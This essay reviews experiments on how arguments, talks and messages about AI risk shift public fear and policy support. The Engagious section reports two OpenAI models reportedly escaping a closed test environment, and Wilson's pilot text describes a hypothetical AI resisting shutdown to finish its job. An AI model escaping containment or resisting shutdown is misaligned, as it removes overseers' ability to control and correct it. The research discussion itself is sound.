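Researchers and campaigners have tested more directly whether ideas about AI affect fear and policy views by giving people an argument, a talk or a news story and measuring their responses. These messages could change what people think a superintelligence would want, how dangerous they think it would be, or which laws they support. Most of the studies measured perceived danger or policy support, and hardly any measured beliefs about motives.

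### Short arguments

Asking readers whether a short warning persuaded them can make it look more effective than it is. Noah Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and about as many said they were now more supportive of federal regulation. But the study had no comparison group, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

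*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on polling that Katja Grace and Nathan Young did for AI Impacts in 2024. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Each person estimated p(doom), read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated p(doom) again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small given that estimates averaged 24%.

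In a group of 500, those percentages mean about 100 people raised their answers and 75 lowered them. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 15. Some of the movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

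One of the eleven arguments was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked ninth at raising p(doom), ahead of two of the serious arguments.

This result makes the compellingness ratings almost useless as a measure of how well an argument supports its conclusion. Participants may have rated whether the claim about music was believable, which it was, without considering whether it had anything to do with human survival. The result also weakens the main finding, because some of the average 1.3-point rise for the serious arguments might have appeared after any text that people took for a warning. If the music argument had raised estimates by half a point, the content of the serious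 arguments would account for only 0.8 points. The control may not have been neutral, since someone could find the idea of machines taking over music sad or threatening, but it is hard to see why such a takeover would make extinction more likely.

The small rise also depended on people hearing only one side. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The counterarguments had the advantage of coming last and going unanswered, so they weren't necessarily better than the arguments. But people who hear about AI risk outside an experiment often hear objections too, so tests of one-sided messages may exaggerate the messages' effect.

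The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about human processes getting out of control. In one, AI gives some people the power to bring about a future that others would find catastrophic. In another, it speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies, and in a third, events move too fast for humans to manage. Arguments about bad new agents raised p(doom) less. This order fits the surveys in which people worried more about criminals and governments than about a hostile machine. But each argument had only about 45 readers. If a typical argument led nine of them to raise their estimates and seven to lower them, two or three readers answering differently could have changed its rank.

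Even some of the arguments about new agents did not depend on a machine's motives. One is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so a "second species" with greater abilities would dominate humans. This is close to the folk model in which a powerful mind naturally rules. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. Another argument is that people will hand over most decisions to AI because it makes better ones, which doesn't require the AI to want power.

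Expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often appeal to it. A reader of the post suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, and many participants had started with a much higher number. Someone who began at 24% and took the experts seriously should have become less worried.

### A talk at Harvard

A talk gives people longer to think about an argument than a paragraph does. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections. Soares also took questions. Harvard's Division of Science hosted the event with the university's library and the Harvard Book Store.

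According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average estimate of existential risk among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median went from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because attendees chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The paper's table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

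| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers probably moved most because the others had already heard most of the case and formed an opinion. The groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with everyone else. The fall among experts comes from two people.

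Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's average estimate of the risk was about ten times the median that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the Harvard question told people to assume that companies would face little interference. People who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are probably more open to the argument than people who would never go, so the same talk might persuade an ordinary audience much less.

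Attendees also had reasons to report a change even if their beliefs hadn't moved much. They had just listened to a speaker argue for a high number, and they knew the organisers would compare their answers from before and after the talk. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first questionnaire, and some may have left because the talk did not convince them. If all 40 kept their original estimates, including them lowers the average rise from 6.4 points to about 4.4.

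Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so he had an interest in showing that his talk worked. The paper discusses self-selection and social pressure, and its numbers are simple enough to check, but it sometimes interprets its results generously. For example, people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. The paper treats this as further evidence that they had really changed their minds, though a charismatic speaker with a bad argument could have the same effect.

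The questionnaire covered danger and priority, but not what an AI would want or whether any particular law was a good idea. During the conversation, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The paper suggests that this point may have influenced the experts. If so, a belief about motives or understanding lowered their estimates, but nobody asked them about that belief.

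### Comparing harms

Campaigners need to know which messages would make people act, because a message can frighten people without making them act. The Seismic Foundation describes itself in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) as a non-profit that wants to make responsible AI "a human priority". In October 2025, it worked with Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations to test 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

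Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages, and picked the most and least compelling. A message scored well if people often chose it as the best and rarely as the worst. Of the six themes, jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk did slightly better with people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

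This method is good at distinguishing between messages that people would all rate highly if they saw them one at a time, but it measures only relative appeal. Respondents had to pick the most and least compelling message in a set 15 times, even if they found all 18 messages alarming or none of them. The scores therefore can't show that a message about jobs changed anyone's mind, or that a message about extinction failed to.

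With only three messages on a theme, the wording of one can shift the theme's average. People disliked one mental health message, which described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* nevertheless concludes that theme matters more than wording. It attributes the weakness of existential risk messages to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. All three explanations are plausible, but the test didn't measure any of them. Seismic's focus groups also complicate the success of messages about jobs, because people who cared deeply about losing work often thought retraining was their own responsibility, not a matter for politics.

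A larger British trial had a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives the scores as 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The scores seem to be relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes very little effort.

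*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, promises evidence that campaigners and funders can use immediately. The group's recent funders included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. Like Seismic, it wanted to find out how to mobilise people, and neither group needed to know what people thought a machine would want in order to do that.

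Messages about extinction change what people worry about, even if they do badly in these contests. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm or a benefit. Neuroscience News reports that they ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, though they remained much more concerned about immediate harms. The two sets of results are compatible, because a headline can make someone more worried about extinction while leaving them more willing to sign a petition about a data centre that would raise their electricity bill than one about extinction.

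Public reactions may also have changed since campaigners ran these tests. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that by September 2026 people outside the AI companies increasingly heard extinction warnings as a safety alarm, much as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety said the next generation of planes had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

### Warnings and incidents

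Something like this seems to have happened in focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women met separately and used dials to record their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a sponsor or give the number of participants.

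In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a recent incident in which two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment in July, which Fortune (2026) also mentions. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious says dangers people had dismissed as conjecture now seemed real to them.

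The incident probably helped, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. A fair test would have randomly assigned some groups to hear the warnings and others to hear about the incident, and kept the rest of the script the same.

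The incident may have persuaded people because it was real or because it was easy to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants read about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a biased face-recognition system, either as one victim's story or as statistics. Every version increased concern, but the stories about victims increased it more, and readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only one not based on a news report, so a story does not have to be real to be persuasive.

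Who delivers a message may matter less than campaigners expect. In an online experiment on AI and energy use, Brodeur and co-authors found that negative messages increased support for regulation whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. This may not apply to the heads of AI companies, because listeners may wonder why they keep building something they call dangerous, or suspect that their warnings are marketing.

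It is less clear what the Engagious participants concluded about the machine. Some mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, which suggests that they imagined a machine with a will of its own, but Hollywood had already come up in the script. They could also have thought that the models were pursuing an assigned task by any means available, or that OpenAI had been careless about security.

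The effect on policy was smaller because there was little opposition to overcome. Participants in the first round already supported six specific measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks
- companies would have to report worrying incidents
- companies would need a way to switch off their AI in a crisis
- the government would tighten export controls on AI chips
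- states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing
- citizens would have more say over data centres.

Conservatives preferred such measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Engagious's story about the incident therefore seems to have changed how people saw the danger more than what they wanted done about it. The broad support also makes it hard to tell whether fear of a machine's motives matters for policy. A proposal to ban superintelligence might have divided participants more and shown whether the frightened ones supported it.

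### Ng's criticism

In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to campaign organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a large study by a British group, probably Social Change Lab, in which messages about extinction did badly and messages about other harms did better, and he predicts a flood of messages about those other harms.

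Ng thinks such campaigns give people a one-sided picture and lead to bad laws. He compares the campaigns to the oil industry's efforts to make people afraid of nuclear power, which he blames for millions of early deaths from air pollution. He also argues that data centres do less environmental damage than the public believes, and that companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes.

Seismic argues that worries about jobs and children can create public demand for measures against AI risks in general, including the catastrophic ones that do badly in its tests. Engagious planned its script to start with familiar concerns, use the credibility gained from them to introduce catastrophe, and then turn to regulation. If a campaigner wants a law because a superintelligence might kill everyone, a voter who hears only about jobs can't judge that reason.

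Testing messages doesn't make them false or insincere. A campaigner can care about both children and extinction, and talk first about the one that people will listen to. Some measures, such as reporting serious incidents, could help with several dangers. Supporters of AI can test their messages too. Engagious tried an optimistic script about AI's benefits for health, food and the economy, but participants mostly didn't believe it. Ng also has a political aim, since he supports a White House proposal that would override state laws limiting AI development. His letter gives no evidence that tested messages caused the public's current worries.

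His criticism is most useful as a reminder that these tests measure persuasion, not understanding. A commenter on Ward's study similarly argued that greater concern is a good sign only if people have also learned something true. By that standard, a story about a machine that hates humans would be a failure even if it raised someone's p(doom).

### Correcting a folk theory

An experiment could test the effect of folk theories directly by explaining to people why one is mistaken and then measuring how their fears change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that humanlike descriptions may make imagined machines vivid, but that their role in debates about existential risk still needs testing.

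Wilson's pilot comes closest to an attempt to change people's minds. Wilson had often heard friends and relatives say that AI is just a machine without desires, and found that explaining instrumental goals to them helped. One of the pilot's four texts therefore describes an AI whose job is to design a nuclear power plant. If it learned that someone was about to switch it off, it would resist even without any wish to live, because it could not finish the job otherwise.

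This text corrects two folk models, the machine that wants nothing and the machine that fears death. It had the smallest effect of the four texts. On Wilson's scoring, it increased concern by an average of 1.24 points and support for regulation by 1.60, while a story about humans gradually losing control increased them by 1.88 and 2.04. With 25 people reading each text, these differences could easily be due to chance.

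The explanation might work better in conversation than in an experiment because Wilson offered it to friends who had just raised the objection it answers, whereas many participants in the pilot may never have doubted that a machine could have goals. The text also introduces the doubtful idea that an AI takes its instructions literally, like a genie. Wilson asked only about concern and regulation, so the results would not show whether readers who became more worried still believed that the machine wanted to live.

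Field's survey of AI experts measured beliefs about motives before and after the short readings, which had little effect. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the three warnings. Readers found Russell's passage, which summarised the alignment problem, the most plausible. One reader complained that a passage had no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

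Field suggests that the experts' views were resistant to change and that some participants may have been defensive. But the readings were a poor test of whether correcting a folk theory works. Joy's essay is mostly about other technologies, and Aschenbrenner's is a dramatic picture of the near future. About 22 people were left per reading, so the survey could have detected only a fairly large effect.

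Even a successful correction might hardly change the average level of fear, because it could worry some people and reassure others. The explanation in Wilson's text should worry people who felt safe because they thought programs want nothing. People who already expected a machine to fight for its life would learn a better reason for the same fear. Pinker's argument that ambition comes from evolution could reassure those who expected a machine to crave power. To detect these differences, researchers would need to ask people what they think the machine wants before correcting them, and then analyze each group separately. Field did ask beforehand, but probably only about eight people per reading started with the tool view.
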